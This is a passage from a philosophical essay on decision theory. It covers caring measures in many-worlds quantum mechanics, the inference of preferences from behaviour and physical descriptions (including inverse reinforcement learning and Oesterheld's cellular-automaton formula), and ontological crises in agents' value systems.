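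In a universe with a single outcome, the swimmer can ignore the version of himself who wakes up without legs, because he is confident that this person will not exist. In a many-worlds universe, that person does exist. According to Price, someone who wants to discount that person's suffering needs a reason compatible with being certain it is real, and a low weight doesn't obviously provide one.

Choosing an array is therefore more like dividing goods within a group. Many people wouldn't let one member of a group suffer badly so that the others could gain a little. Price also imagines a parent who can leave $1,000 to each of seven children, or $1,100 to six of them and $1,000 to the seventh. The unequal division leaves nobody worse off, but many people would reject it as unjust. Someone could reject an unequal division among her successors for the same reason.

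Greaves answers that all of the successors are the agent herself, which makes her decision more like an ordinary gamble than like a parent's. Price replies that it makes no difference in decision theory whether the people an agent cares about are later versions of her. If he cares about the happiness of a group of children and then learns that he will be reincarnated as one of them, he can keep exactly the same preferences without being irrational.

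### Wanting at least one successor to win

Price suggests that someone might buy lottery tickets to make sure that one of her successors wins the jackpot, accepting a small loss for all the others. *Has the Born rule been proven?* (2009) describes a similar character, the Optimist, who cares only about the branch with the largest reward. The paper calls him callous but probably not irrational.

Suppose Anna's only preference is that at least one successor wins. Her utility function assigns 1 to an array if it includes a winner and 0 if it doesn't.

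| Total weight of the winning branches | Value by the Born rule | Value to Anna |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

She would pay a lot to raise the weight of the branches in which she wins from zero to one in a million, but nothing to raise it from there to a half, or from a half to one.

Ordinary attitudes to risk do not work this way. Suppose a cautious man's utility for money is the square root of the amount in pounds, so that £100 has a utility of 10. A 0.5 chance of £100 then has an expected utility of 5, and he would rather have £26 for certain, which has a utility of about 5.1. But he would still prefer a 0.6 chance of £100 to a 0.5 chance, because its expected utility is 6. He is cautious because he values each further pound less than the last, and he still gives each possible outcome its full probability.

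Anna also differs from a gambler who wants to win at least one of two tosses in a universe with a single course of events. If each toss gives him a 0.5 chance of winning, he succeeds with a probability of 3/4. He is pleased if each chance rises to 0.6, because his probability of success rises to 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84. Anna already has what she wants, because all four sequences of results occur in a many-worlds universe. Her preference concerns how outcomes in different branches combine, like the wish in Dai's vaccine example that at least one of two copies be immune.

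If Anna means this literally, she has hardly any preferences between her actual options. Even if she never buys a ticket, a strange sequence of accidents may leave a winning one in her pocket in some branch of tiny weight. Every array she can choose would then include a winner, so she would be indifferent between them all. The worry that choices reveal nothing is therefore correct for someone like her, because she ignores the weights that made other people's choices informative.

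To have a practical preference, she must ignore branches below some tiny weight, say one in a billion. She then has to explain why a branch's weight matters up to that threshold but not above it.

### Wallace's reply

Some concerns about distribution can be included in the utilities of individual branches. If a successor who keeps his legs will feel guilty about the twin who doesn't, his outcome is worth less, and one can still average by weight. Wallace recommends this adjustment. If no adjustment can capture a preference, it violates his continuity axiom, which roughly requires that a very small change in an act never reverses a strict preference. Anna's preference violates the axiom because the value she assigns jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as the winning weight rises above zero, or above her threshold.

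Wallace defends continuity by arguing that no physical agent can prepare a quantum state with perfect precision or tell apart two acts that are close enough, so no agent can act on a preference that depends on such small differences. *Analysis of Wallace's Proof* objects that an imprecise agent should compare whole neighbourhoods of similar acts, and that Wallace already assumes a kind of continuity by letting her rank single acts.

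Adjusting the utilities too freely can also make the Born rule empty. Suppose the description of each outcome includes the whole array around it. We can then take any ranking of arrays that has a utility function, give every branch the value of the array it belongs to, and average by weight. Since the weights add up to 1, the average is the value of the array. Every agent with such a ranking, even Anna, would obey the Born rule, so the rule would exclude nothing. This is Broome's emptiness problem again, and to avoid it Wallace would need a rule for which facts about other branches may count as part of an outcome.

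Continuity doesn't exclude everyone who cares about distribution, either. Suppose Ben values an array at its average payoff minus half the standard deviation, a measure of how unequal the payoffs are. The value he assigns changes smoothly with the weights and stays the same when a branch is divided into equal parts. If all his successors get £10, the array is worth 10 to him. If successors with a total weight of 0.01 get £110 instead, the average rises to 11, but the standard deviation is about 9.95, so the array is worth only about 6 to him and he would prefer that no successor got the extra £100.

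Wallace can appeal to *diachronic consistency* to rule out Ben's preference. This principle requires a person's preferences to agree with those of her successors. If each of Ben's successors comes to care only about his own branch, those offered the extra £100 will want it and the others will have no objection, so Ben's preference conflicts with theirs. Wallace says that widespread conflict of this kind would make agency impossible in a many-worlds universe.

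*One world versus many* (2009) regards consistency over time as something people achieve only roughly and for short periods. Someone may strongly want her successors to lead different lives, although each successor will later care only about their own life. A society might settle a political dispute by arranging for different policies in different branches. These people conflict with their successors in the same way as Dai's egoist did after being copied. Wanting a different future from the one your successors will want isn't obviously a mistake. Ben could also avoid the conflict if his successors went on caring about all the branches, as he does.

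### Is the result of a measurement an indexical fact?

So far we have assumed that Anna knows everything about her future. Some philosophers think she still doesn't know which result *she* will see. Simon Saunders argued that before such a measurement, a person should expect to see one result or the other without knowing which. She shouldn't expect oblivion, since two people will survive, and she can't expect to see both results at once, since nobody will.

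Greaves denies this. If a woman is about to split into two observers, one who sees up and one who sees down, she should be certain that she will see up and certain that she will see down, although nobody will see both together. Each successor has something to be uncertain about only after the measurement and before she looks at the result. Her position is then like that of Lewis's two gods, since she may know everything about the array of branches and still hope that she is in a winning one. This hope is an indexical preference, but the woman can't have it before the measurement, because there isn't yet a single successor for it to be about.

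Ismael (2003), in *How to Combine Chance and Determinism*, accepts that nobody can refer to "my result" before the measurement. She takes the probability of the result "up" to be the probability of getting "up" *here*, where "here" refers to a different branch for each of the observer's successors. In her view, the probabilities measure how surprised each successor should be by what she sees, given the history they share. Ismael regards the difficulty as a peculiarity of language, because one could ask about each branch beforehand if the branches had names.

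Alastair Wilson proposed in 2013, as Jansson notes, that the other branches are other possibilities rather than parts of what is actual. Anna would then be choosing under uncertainty about which possible world is hers, much as Savage supposed. Price's swimmer would no longer have a legless twin to worry about, only the thought that he might have lost his legs himself. The equations are the same on either view, but the objects of preference are different. People can care about how the branches combine if they are parts of one world, but if each branch is a possible world, a preference about the whole array is a preference about how possibilities are distributed.

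In *Against Self-Location*, the philosopher of physics Emily Adlam (2024) argues against the idea that there are correct probabilities for where one is within a world. She distinguishes *pure* self-locating uncertainty from a superficial kind. Not knowing the time is usually superficial, because the alternatives belong to different possible worlds, as they did when Anna lost track of the date. The uncertainty is pure if the alternatives all belong to the same possible world and everyone involved has the same experiences, so that nothing physical determines which of them "I" am.

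Adlam adapts an example from the philosopher David Albert. Someone makes five copies of a sleeping woman, destroys the original, and assigns the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10 to the copies at random. Each copy spends a year in a coma and receives food in proportion to her number, so they end up with very different masses. On waking, each must bet on her own number, and since they think alike, they will all make the same bet. If they want as many winners as possible, they should bet on 1, because two copies have it. If they care about each copy in proportion to her mass, they should bet on 10, provided the heaviest copy outweighs the two lightest together.

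Once the copies have decided how much each of them matters, there is nothing left to find out. If they give copy i a weight of cᵢ, the probability that best serves their goal is

pᵢ = cᵢ / (the sum of all the weights)

Adlam concludes that probabilities of pure self-location express only what people care about, as Greaves's caring measure does, and that rationality requires at most that they be consistent. Probabilities for an ordinary bet are different, because a gambler who wants as much money as possible still has to find out how often the coin lands heads.

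Adlam's argument is a problem for Greaves as well as for the accounts based on self-location. Greaves can agree that the weights describe a way of caring, but she also says that rational people must care in this way, and Adlam denies that anyone must. The dispute also matters to physics, because the evidence for quantum mechanics consists largely of results that agree with its probabilities. Greaves conjectures that a caring measure could support the theory as well as ordinary probabilities do, since it would fix the same betting odds. Adlam doubts that a result can support a theory if the observer learns from it only where she is within a world.

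Wilson may be able to avoid this problem. Adlam treats uncertainty about one's branch as pure because she counts a multiverse as one possible world. If each branch is its own possible world, this uncertainty is superficial by her definition, and she allows that there are often correct probabilities in such cases. But Wilson would then have to explain why the weights measure how probable the different worlds are.

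### What bets could show

Suppose one person believes that only one result of a quantum measurement will occur, with the probability given by the Born rule. A second cares about all her successors in proportion to their weights, and a third thinks of the weights as probabilities about where she will find herself. If they value money equally, they will accept and refuse the same bets on quantum measurements. An observer could not work out from any series of such bets which of the three he was observing, because the second person's degree of caring equals the probability the others use, and multiplying either by the same utility gives the same number.

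Bets can identify people who don't average by weight. Someone who counts branches would pay for a subdivision that left the prizes and total weights unchanged, if she could find a way to count. Anna wouldn't pay to increase the winning weight once it was above her threshold.

One can also compare a quantum lottery with a bet on something that is the same in every branch, such as a distant digit of pi that nobody has calculated. Suppose one ticket wins if that digit is 7, and another wins in quantum branches with a total weight of 0.01. Someone who follows the Born rule prefers the pi ticket, which has a 0.1 chance of winning. If Anna is certain of the many-worlds interpretation, she prefers the quantum ticket, because it guarantees that at least one of her successors wins, whereas with the pi ticket they all win or all lose.

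Her choice also depends on how much she believes in the other branches. If she gives the interpretation a probability of q, and thinks that otherwise only one outcome occurs, the quantum ticket is worth

q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0.01

to her. This exceeds 0.1 only if q is above 1/11, or about 9 per cent. If she buys the ticket on pi, an observer can't tell whether she cares about her successors in proportion to their weights or wants at least one of them to win but doubts that they will all exist.

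## Finding a person's preferences in a physical description

An observer who sees only which lottery ticket Anna buys can't separate what she wants from what she believes. Suppose he instead has a complete physical history of her universe. It gives the state of every particle at every moment, so it covers her brain as well as her purchases. But it doesn't label any of the particles as a pianist or any of their movements as a choice.

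Before the observer can infer from this record that Anna ranked one option above another, he has to draw a boundary around the part of the world that has her preferences. He also has to decide what her options were and what she believed about them, because, as Hausman pointed out, choices reveal preferences only in combination with beliefs.

So far we have taken the boundary for granted, because a pianist is easy to recognise. The blogger niplav (2023) raises the question of where it lies as an objection to *preference utilitarianism*, the moral view that we should satisfy everyone's preferences as far as possible. As with Shah's construction, a test based only on behaviour would attribute preferences to every physical system, even a stone, which niplav calls nonsensical. Considering only things that behave like agents doesn't help much, because natural selection behaves rather like an agent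 that wants more copies of DNA, and few people think we ought to provide them. Even within a human brain, it is unclear which processes are the preferences.

### Utility functions for patterns of cells

Oesterheld (2018), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, tries to cover all of these steps with one formula. He wants to start from physics alone, whereas economists and game theorists usually start with a list of agents and their utility functions, as if the agents stood outside the world. The physics he chooses is very simple.

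A *cellular automaton* is a world made of cells, each in one of finitely many states, with a rule that determines the next state of every cell. In the best-known example, the Game of Life, the cells form a square grid and are either on or off. A cell that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a cell that is off turns on if exactly three are. Everything else in this world, including patterns that travel across the grid, follows from the rule. Oesterheld's definition is more general and does not require a grid or neighbours. He uses the word "structure" for a pattern of states on some finite set of cells, and his utility functions rank whole histories.

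He asks how we would find out what a very odd organism wanted. We might put it in different environments and see what it increased in all of them. But some things increase anyway. Disorder grows almost everywhere, so finding more of it afterwards wouldn't show that the organism wanted it.

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, can express this idea. For a structure s that exists at time step i and a utility function u,

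P(u | s at i) = P(s at i | u) × P(u) / P(s at i)

The left-hand side is the probability that u is the structure's utility function. Oesterheld treats "u is the goal of s" as equivalent to "someone who chose s wanted to maximise u", because he does not think that the cells contain a true intention. P(s at i | u) is the probability that an approximately rational chooser with that goal would have put s at i.

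Suppose 1,000 structures would fit in a space, and the chooser picks at random among those that serve the goal equally well. The structure we find there both preserves a nearby pattern and increases disorder.

| Goal | Structures that serve it | P(u) | Chance of choosing s | Product | P(u) given s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preserve the pattern | 2 | 0.01 | 1/2 | 0.005 | 82% |
| Increase disorder | 500 | 0.09 | 1/500 | 0.00018 | 3% |
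| None (all histories equal) | 1,000 | 0.90 | 1/1,000 | 0.0009 | 15% |

Preserving the pattern comes out as the likeliest goal, although it began as the least likely, because so few structures would have achieved it.

These results depend on P(u), the probability of each goal before we look at the structure. Oesterheld suggests a prior due to the mathematician Ray Solomonoff, which gives higher probability to utility functions that a shorter computer program can describe. Without such a prior, the best explanation of any structure would be a utility function that, like Shah's, assigns high utility to a history just because it contains that structure. Specifying one structure among 1,000 takes about ten binary digits, and under Solomonoff's prior each further digit roughly halves a hypothesis's probability. The function's prior is therefore about 0.001, and a chooser with that goal would certainly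 pick s. The product is again about 0.001, so this tailor-made goal explains s about as well as having no goal does.

Oesterheld's approach also avoids the question of what a structure in a deterministic world could have done instead, because the imagined chooser selects a structure and the laws then determine what happens. But the observer still needs a theory of how a rational chooser would select one, and Oesterheld admits that the dispute between causal and evidential decision theory makes such a theory hard to provide.

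The words "at i" in the formula specify the structure's time, as "now" would. Its place is already fixed by the cells it consists of. Without a date, two identical structures occupying the same cells at different times would have the same utility function, and neither could care about its own happiness without caring about the other's. Oesterheld considered giving them one utility function and applying it only to what happens from each structure's own time onwards. He decided against this because cases like Newcomb's problem suggest that the past may depend on what an agent does in the present.

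A structure's welfare in a history h is the average of the utilities that its possible goals assign to h, weighted by their probabilities:

welfare of s at i = the sum, over all u, of P(u | s at i) × u(h)

To judge a history, one adds up the welfare of every structure at every time, so nobody has to draw a boundary around Anna. The sum includes her brain, the left half of her brain, and her brain together with the piano. Oesterheld relies on meaningless structures having only the trivial goal in the table's last row, which can't affect any comparison. This may take care of a random patch of cells, but it is less clear that it takes care of Anna's brain minus one cell. Her preferences can be attributed to that structure almost as well as to her whole brain, and there are very many structures like it, so the sum may count her many times over.

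Oesterheld lists several other problems with his formula. Nobody can compute it, even for a small automaton, because it runs over all possible utility functions and uses an incomputable prior. Applying it to our world would require complete information about every particle and a translation into the actual laws of physics. The total may be infinite or depend on the order of addition, although one can sometimes compare two histories by adding up the differences between them. Doubling a utility function leaves the preferences the same but doubles their weight in the total, and he sets this problem aside. He also leaves the two main probability distributions unspecified and calls them ultimately subjective. If trivial structures with trivial preferences dominated the total, that would count heavily against the proposal, but nobody can check whether they do.

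### One pattern of behaviour, three sets of values

Suppose the observer knows where Anna's boundary is, what her options are, and what she would do in every possible situation, but not her ranking. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that he still can't work out what she wants.

Anna's *policy*, π, is the list of what she does in each situation. A *reward function*, R, assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each situation, and serves here as a utility function. A situation may include a record of everything that has happened so far, so R can also represent preferences about histories. A *planner* is whatever leads from rewards to actions, including all of a person's skills and biases. A planner and a reward function together explain Anna's behaviour if the planner turns that reward function into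 π.

It is easy to construct such pairs. Let

R_π(s, a) = 1 if Anna does a in situation s, and R_π(s, a) = 0 if she does not

Let g be the greedy planner, which always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and let −g be the planner that always takes the action with the lowest. Let p_π be a planner that follows π whatever the rewards are.

| Pair | Reward for what Anna does | Reward for anything else | Description of Anna |
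|---|---|---|---|
| (g, R_π) | 1 | 0 | rational, and wants to do exactly what she does |
| (−g, −R_π) | −1 | 0 | anti-rational, and hates everything she does |
| (p_π, 0) | 0 | 0 | indifferent, and acts without wanting anything |

All three pairs predict the same behaviour in every situation, so watching Anna for longer won't help. This makes the problem worse than an older one in *inverse reinforcement learning*, which means inferring a reward function from behaviour. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) recounts that Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell acknowledged in 2000 that several reward functions can fit the same behaviour, even if the person always chooses the best action. Observing people in several environments can reduce that ambiguity, but not the ambiguity between the three pairs, because π already covers every environment.

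It would also be hard to act on Anna's behalf, because whatever a helper does, some reward function that fits her behaviour makes his conduct at least half as bad as it could be.

When several explanations fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Suppose a friend gives the sensible explanation that Anna loves playing but underestimates how much practice a sonata needs. Adding a short instruction to apply the planner to the rewards turns a program for this explanation, or for any other pair that fits, into a program for π. So no pair can be much simpler than π. But adding a few lines to a program for π is also enough to produce any of the three pairs in the table, so they are among the simplest explanations.

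The friend's account is probably longer, because it has to state which of Anna's actions are mistakes and how serious each mistake is. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, people offered different amounts for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers. A full account of someone's values would have to specify how much such irrelevant numbers affect her, and why they affect her more when she buys chocolate than when she buys wine.

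This part of the argument is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it with evidence that judgements of rationality vary too much for any simple rule to derive them from behaviour. For example, Americans and Indians explain the same conduct differently. Armstrong and Mindermann also concede that the length of a program depends on the programming language, and that one could design a language in which the friend's account was a single symbol. But the designer would already have to know the right account.

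We can also construct the opposite of the friend's account without relying on any conjecture. If we reverse all of Anna's rewards and have her planner treat every reward as its negative, the account predicts exactly the same behavior. It is only about two minus signs longer than the original, so a preference for simplicity won't reliably exclude it.

### Using what we know about people

Nobody believes that Anna hates everything she does. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is being irrational. They conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and don't come from observation. They call these *normative assumptions*.

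Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, tested what such assumptions can achieve. They give the example of a student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. Because we know that people underestimate how long things take, we don't infer that he wanted to lose sleep and miss the deadline. If we explained his behaviour by impatience, we might conclude that he enjoys writing at night.

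The natural assumption that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks isn't enough to identify his preferences, because someone who always did what he least wanted would be consistent too. We can rule out this anti-rational reading by adding the assumption that people usually come close to getting what they want. Alternatively, we can start with tasks in which we already know what the person wants, learn from them how he plans, and use that to infer what he wants in the other tasks.

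Shah and colleagues tried both approaches on simulated agents that moved around a grid of good and bad squares. Some of the agents were overconfident, some looked only a few steps ahead, and some discounted the future as Ben does. An agent that discounted the future this way might set out for a large reward, pass a smaller one on the way and stay there. An observer who assumed it was rational would think it preferred the smaller reward. Learning the agents' biases from data sometimes gave better results than assuming the wrong bias. But the neural network that did the learning planned imprecisely, which reduced accuracy by more than the method improved it. Shah and colleagues recommend combining data with what we already know about human biases.

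Even a correct model of a person's psychology may not be enough to identify their preferences. Suppose we know exactly how Ben discounts the future and can watch him forever. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) proves that, for three models of how such a person plans, several reward functions can still fit his behaviour, and they can predict different choices if he discounted differently. So we could fail to find out what Ben would choose without his impatience.

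The observer with the complete physical history can also look inside the brain. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine that Alice is playing poker against Bob. She holds three kings and two tens, which only a very unlikely hand could beat, but Bob has been betting confidently. She stays in. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be in love with him, want him to win, and have concluded from his confidence that he will. If we found that her brain calculated her chance of winning from the cards, and that she stayed in when it was above one half, we would say that she wanted money. If her brain calculated that chance from Bob's manner, and she stayed in when it was below one half, we would say that she wanted Bob to win.

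This seems the most promising way to break the tie, because the two calculations are physically different even though they lead to the same action. But the observer would first have to work out which brain process stands for the cards and which for Bob's manner, based on what causes each process and what it does. He could also watch what Alice does when she knows Bob's hand, but he would then be relying on the assumptions he already makes about people.

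### A ranking that fits two minds

Alice's two motives come with different beliefs about who will win. In Jeffrey's framework, even a complete ranking of propositions may not separate beliefs from values. Suppose Anna distinguishes only three possible worlds, in which she plays well tonight, doesn't play, or plays badly. The table lists every proposition she can form about them, from best to worst, with two sets of probabilities and utilities.

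| Proposition | Probability (first set) | Utility (first set) | Probability (second set) | Utility (second set) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| plays well | 1/3 | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| plays well or doesn't play | 2/3 | 1/2 | 5/6 | 2/5 |
| doesn't play | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| plays (well or badly) | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 |
| any of the three | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| doesn't play or plays badly | 2/3 | −1/2 | 1/2 | −2/3 |
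| plays badly | 1/3 | −1 | 1/6 | −2 |

Both sets obey Jeffrey's averaging formula. In the first, Anna thinks a good and a bad performance equally likely, and she dreads a bad one as much as she hopes for a good one. In the second, she thinks a good performance three times as likely as a bad one, but she dreads a bad one three times as much as she hopes for a good one. Her greater confidence exactly offsets her greater dread, so both sets put the seven propositions in the same order.

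This is an instance of a general rule, which Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, sets out for economists. If we scale utilities so that a proposition that is certain to be true has a utility of 0, then for a suitable number c we can replace P and U with

P′(A) = P(A) × (1 + c × U(A))

U′(A) = U(A) / (1 + c × U(A))

provided that 1 + c × U(A) is positive for every proposition A. The product of probability and utility stays the same, and a proposition with a higher U also has a higher U′. The second set in the table has c = 1/2. With c = −1/2, the three worlds get probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2 and utilities of 2, 0 and −2/3, and Anna now expects to play badly rather than well. (Three worlds illustrate the rule but don't meet Bolker's condition that every proposition divides into finer ones.)

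The observer can't settle the matter with a bet. If he asks whether Anna would rather have £10 if she plays well or £10 if she plays badly, he can infer her probabilities from her answer only if he assumes that accepting a bet doesn't change how likely she thinks each performance is. The transformation can also affect whether that assumption holds. *Probability is real and value is complex* describes a traveller who can go left or right and may be in either of two worlds. In Left World, the left path leads to a splendid city, worth 1, and the right path to bandits, worth −1. In Right World, the left path leads to a swamp, worth −1/2, and the right path to a pleasant village, worth 1/2.

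Suppose all four combinations are equally likely. Going left is worth 1/4 and going right −1/4, and her choice tells her nothing about which world she is in. If we transform these numbers with c = −1/2, she still prefers to go left. But the probability of Left World is now 2/7 if she goes left and 2/3 if she goes right, so choosing either path is evidence that it is the wrong one. To exclude the new numbers, the observer has to assume that she regards her choice as independent of the world she is in.

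Savage's theory avoids the problem because it includes preferences among acts that nobody could perform. Jeffrey thought it an advantage that his own theory doesn't require such preferences, but leaving them out provides less information about a person's beliefs.

Probabilities become unique again if utility has no upper or lower limit. Any c other than zero would then make 1 + c × U(A) negative for some proposition A, so only the zero and unit of the utility scale remain arbitrary. A person whose utility has no limits in either direction must at least rank no proposition as best and none as worst, but Broome notes that this is not enough, and he doesn't know what else is needed.

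A more practical solution is to ask Anna what she expects as well as what she prefers. If she is as confident of playing well as of playing badly, c must be zero, and only the first set fits. *Qualitative grounds of quantitative probability* proves more generally that, under certain conditions, a finite ranking of alternatives and a finite ranking of someone's confidence in various propositions together determine a single probability function. The need for a second ranking is a problem for anyone who hoped to start from preferences alone, but not for the observer with the complete physical history. He can look for Anna's confidence in her brain as well as in her choices, although he still has to work out which brain process it is.

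### Real patterns and judgements about mistakes

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that we could attribute beliefs and desires without finding an object in the brain for each of them. We take what he called the *intentional stance* towards something when we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it should believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. Oesterheld's formula reverses this procedure, using what a structure does to infer what a rational chooser would have wanted.

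Dennett imagined Martians who could predict the movement of every particle on Earth but had no concept of beliefs or desires. If they watched a stockbroker order 500 shares in General Motors, they could predict each movement of his fingers and each vibration of his vocal cords. But they might not notice that countless other movements would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. Dennett considered this a real pattern, which one can see only by ignoring most of the physical detail. His paper *Real Patterns* (1991) makes a similar point about the Game of Life. One could in principle build an enormous arrangement of cells that played chess, and someone who recognised it as a chess player could predict its moves without calculating what each cell would do.

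This is a good answer to two of the three readings of Anna. To write down (g, R_π) or (p_π, 0), one must already know everything she would do. An observer who has watched her for a week and thinks she wants to finish her sonata can predict that she will look for another piano if hers breaks. He could predict nothing if he had noted only that she gets a reward of 1 for whatever she does. Armstrong and Mindermann remove this advantage by supplying the complete policy in advance. They also require a perfect fit, whereas Dennett accepts a description that is sometimes wrong if it is brief and mostly right.

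The anti-rational version of the friend's account is a harder case because it predicts as well as the original. Dennett excludes it by assuming from the start that the agent is roughly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann would call this a normative assumption, and they present their result as an instance of Hume's claim that one can't derive an "ought" from an "is". But saying that Anna wants to play doesn't imply that she ought to, just as we can recognise that a burglar wants the jewels without approving. The assumption seems to be about the word "want". We normally say that someone wants a result if she steers towards it in all sorts of circumstances and overcomes obstacles to reach it, so we don't need a moral judgement to reject the idea that Anna has hated the piano all her life and practised by mistake.

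Value judgements are harder to avoid where a person's attitudes conflict. On Monday, Ben prefers to wait for the larger payment, and on Tuesday he takes the $100. One observer describes Tuesday's choice as a lapse, and another thinks Ben now really prefers to have the money at once. Both can predict everything he does, including his regret on Wednesday. They could ask Ben, but people's assessments of their own values vary even with the order of the questions. If the observers decide that his regret counts for more than his choice, they are deciding which of his attitudes represents what he wants. I don't think the complete physical history would settle this, because they might agree about every fact in it, including what happened in his brain on all three days, and still disagree about what he wants.

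Dennett accepted that two interpretations could work equally well and that there might then be no further fact about which was right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* suggests instead that if someone's preferences fit the expected utility formula, the best explanation seems to be that the formula has uncovered the beliefs and desires behind them. This argument is persuasive when one explanation is clearly better than its rivals, as with Anna's love of the piano. It is less persuasive for Ben's $100, or for Anna's hopes and fears about tonight if all we have is her ranking of the seven propositions.

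## What a desire refers to when the description of the world changes

Two observers can agree about everything in Ben's brain and still disagree about what he wants. People can also have trouble working out what they themselves want when they change their minds about what the world contains.

Anna pays into a savings account every month because she wants her future self to be comfortable. She thinks of her future self as one older woman. Then she comes to believe that a machine will copy her tonight, and that two people will wake up tomorrow remembering the account. She can have £100 paid to the person with her original body, or £60 paid to each of them. She knows exactly what will happen in either case, but she doesn't know which option is better for "my future self".

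| What "my future self" might mean | £100 to the original body | £60 to each |
|---|---|---|
| the person with her original body | 100 | 60 |
| everyone who remembers being her, added up | 100 | 120 |
| everyone who remembers being her, averaged | 50 | 60 |
| whichever of them is better off | 100 | 60 |
| nobody | 0 | 0 |

Anna has only ever expected one successor, so the first four readings have always matched, and her past choices fit all four. She may also be drawn to the last reading, because she had one particular woman in mind and neither of the two women has a better claim to have her memories.

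Anna would face the same question if she came to believe in the many-worlds interpretation, but there physics gives each branch a weight, whereas the copying machine supplies none. If she cares about her successors in proportion to their weights, as Greaves recommends, she can keep making the same choices as when she believed in a single future. *Do Not Tile the Lightcone with Your Confused Ontology* (Kulveit, 2025) suggests that the idea of a single continuing self may not fit other kinds of mind at all.

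An agent's *ontology* is its model of the world, with its own list of possible states and things. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, Peter de Blanc (2011) says an agent faces an *ontological crisis* when it replaces its ontology with one for which its utility function isn't defined. Suppose an agent that believes in classical physics wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it adopts a quantum model that doesn't include atoms, it can no longer tell which states it prefers.

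### A corridor with an extra position

De Blanc's solution is to translate the new model into the old one. He considers models with a finite number of states. At each step the agent acts, the model moves to a new state that depends on the act and the previous state, and the agent observes something that depends on the new state. For each state n of the new model, a map φ gives the probability that it corresponds to each state s of the old one. The agent can then use its old utility function U to evaluate the new states:

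U_new(n) = the sum, over all old states s, of φ(s given n) × U(s)

To find φ, de Blanc also constructs a second map, from the old model to the new one. The two maps should allow each model to simulate the other. To check this, de Blanc translates a state of the new model into the old model, predicts the result of an action there, translates the result back, and compares it with the new model's prediction. A state and its translation should also lead to the same observations. A computer program adjusts both maps to make the total mismatch as small as it can. The method uses only the structure of the models, not the names of their states, so two models with the same structure should match exactly.

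De Blanc tested it on an agent that can move left or right along a corridor. The agent can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between, and it wants to be at the right end. It first believes the corridor has four positions, then discovers there are five. The table shows the best map his program found. The last column shows the result of applying the same map to a different wish.

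| New position | Matching old position | Utility if it wants the right end | Utility if it wants the old third position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | about 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

An agent that wants to reach the right end of the corridor should still go there, as de Blanc expected. He thought one might just about defend stopping a step short, since the corridor is longer than the agent believed, but any other answer would be counterintuitive.

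The other wish is harder to translate. In the old corridor, the third position from the left was also the second from the right, but in the new one these are different positions. The map assigns the full utility to the second from the right, although the agent never had a reason to prefer one description to the other. Anna's case raises the same problem, because "the person with my body" and "the person with my memories" no longer refer to the same person.

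The simulation isn't perfect either. An agent that moves right from the second of five positions arrives at the third. If we translate its starting position into the old model, move right in that model and translate back, the maps give the third position a probability of only about 0.28 and the fourth 0.72.

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it is impractical for large models. His program started from random values and found several different solutions, and he reported the best from ten runs. The method does not yet cover continuous models or agents whose senses change. He wanted to start work on the subject rather than settle it, and suggested studying how people reinterpret their own values.

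The method would also restrict Anna's answer before she had thought about it. The map treats a state with two successors as if it were uncertain which state with one successor it matched. If it gives each successor a probability of 1/2, Anna's options are worth 50 and 60, as they are when she averages. If it always picks the successor with the original body, they are worth 100 and 60. To get 120 for the second option, the map would have to match two women with £60 each to one woman with £120, though neither woman has £120 in her account. So the method is biased against adding the two women's amounts together, though nobody has given a reason why Anna shouldn't add them.

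### How people avoid the problem

In *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (2012), Wei Dai imagines a robot that collects loose change around its owner's house. Its model of the world contains coins, furniture, people and pets. A prankster replaces this model with one based on particle physics, and the robot crashes because its utility function takes a list of objects as input and the new model supplies a list of particles.

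People who learn particle physics still function normally. Dai thinks this is because they keep their everyday model and add a few formulas for situations where physics makes better predictions. One commenter on his post observed that learning that apples are made of atoms doesn't make them harder to eat. Keeping the everyday model allows people to benefit from physics without deciding which movements of particles are pains, or which particles are themselves.

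In Dai's view, the everyday model treats oneself, other people and inanimate matter as basic kinds of thing. In that model, a person can be selfish just by treating the object labelled "self" differently from the rest. Dai doubts that this will keep working if people have many copies, or if minds merge into groups without clear boundaries. Anna's difficulty with her savings supports his doubt, since her everyday model allows only one future Anna.

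Losing faith in God, by contrast, seems to Dai a mild crisis at most, because the believer's world loses its gods but still contains people and matter. A commenter argued that this is actually the harder case. If coins turn out to consist of particles, one can in principle look for the particles that make them up, but a utility function that refers to something that turns out not to exist no longer refers to anything.

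Another commenter proposed a general solution that combines two processes. The physical world produces a person's everyday model by acting on her senses and brain, and she then makes value judgements about what is in the model. The combined process gives a value to every physical situation she could be in, but it gives the wrong value whenever her model is wrong. If Anna wrongly believes that she played her whole sonata, it gives the evening the same value as if she had.

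### Ghosts, trees and distant strangers

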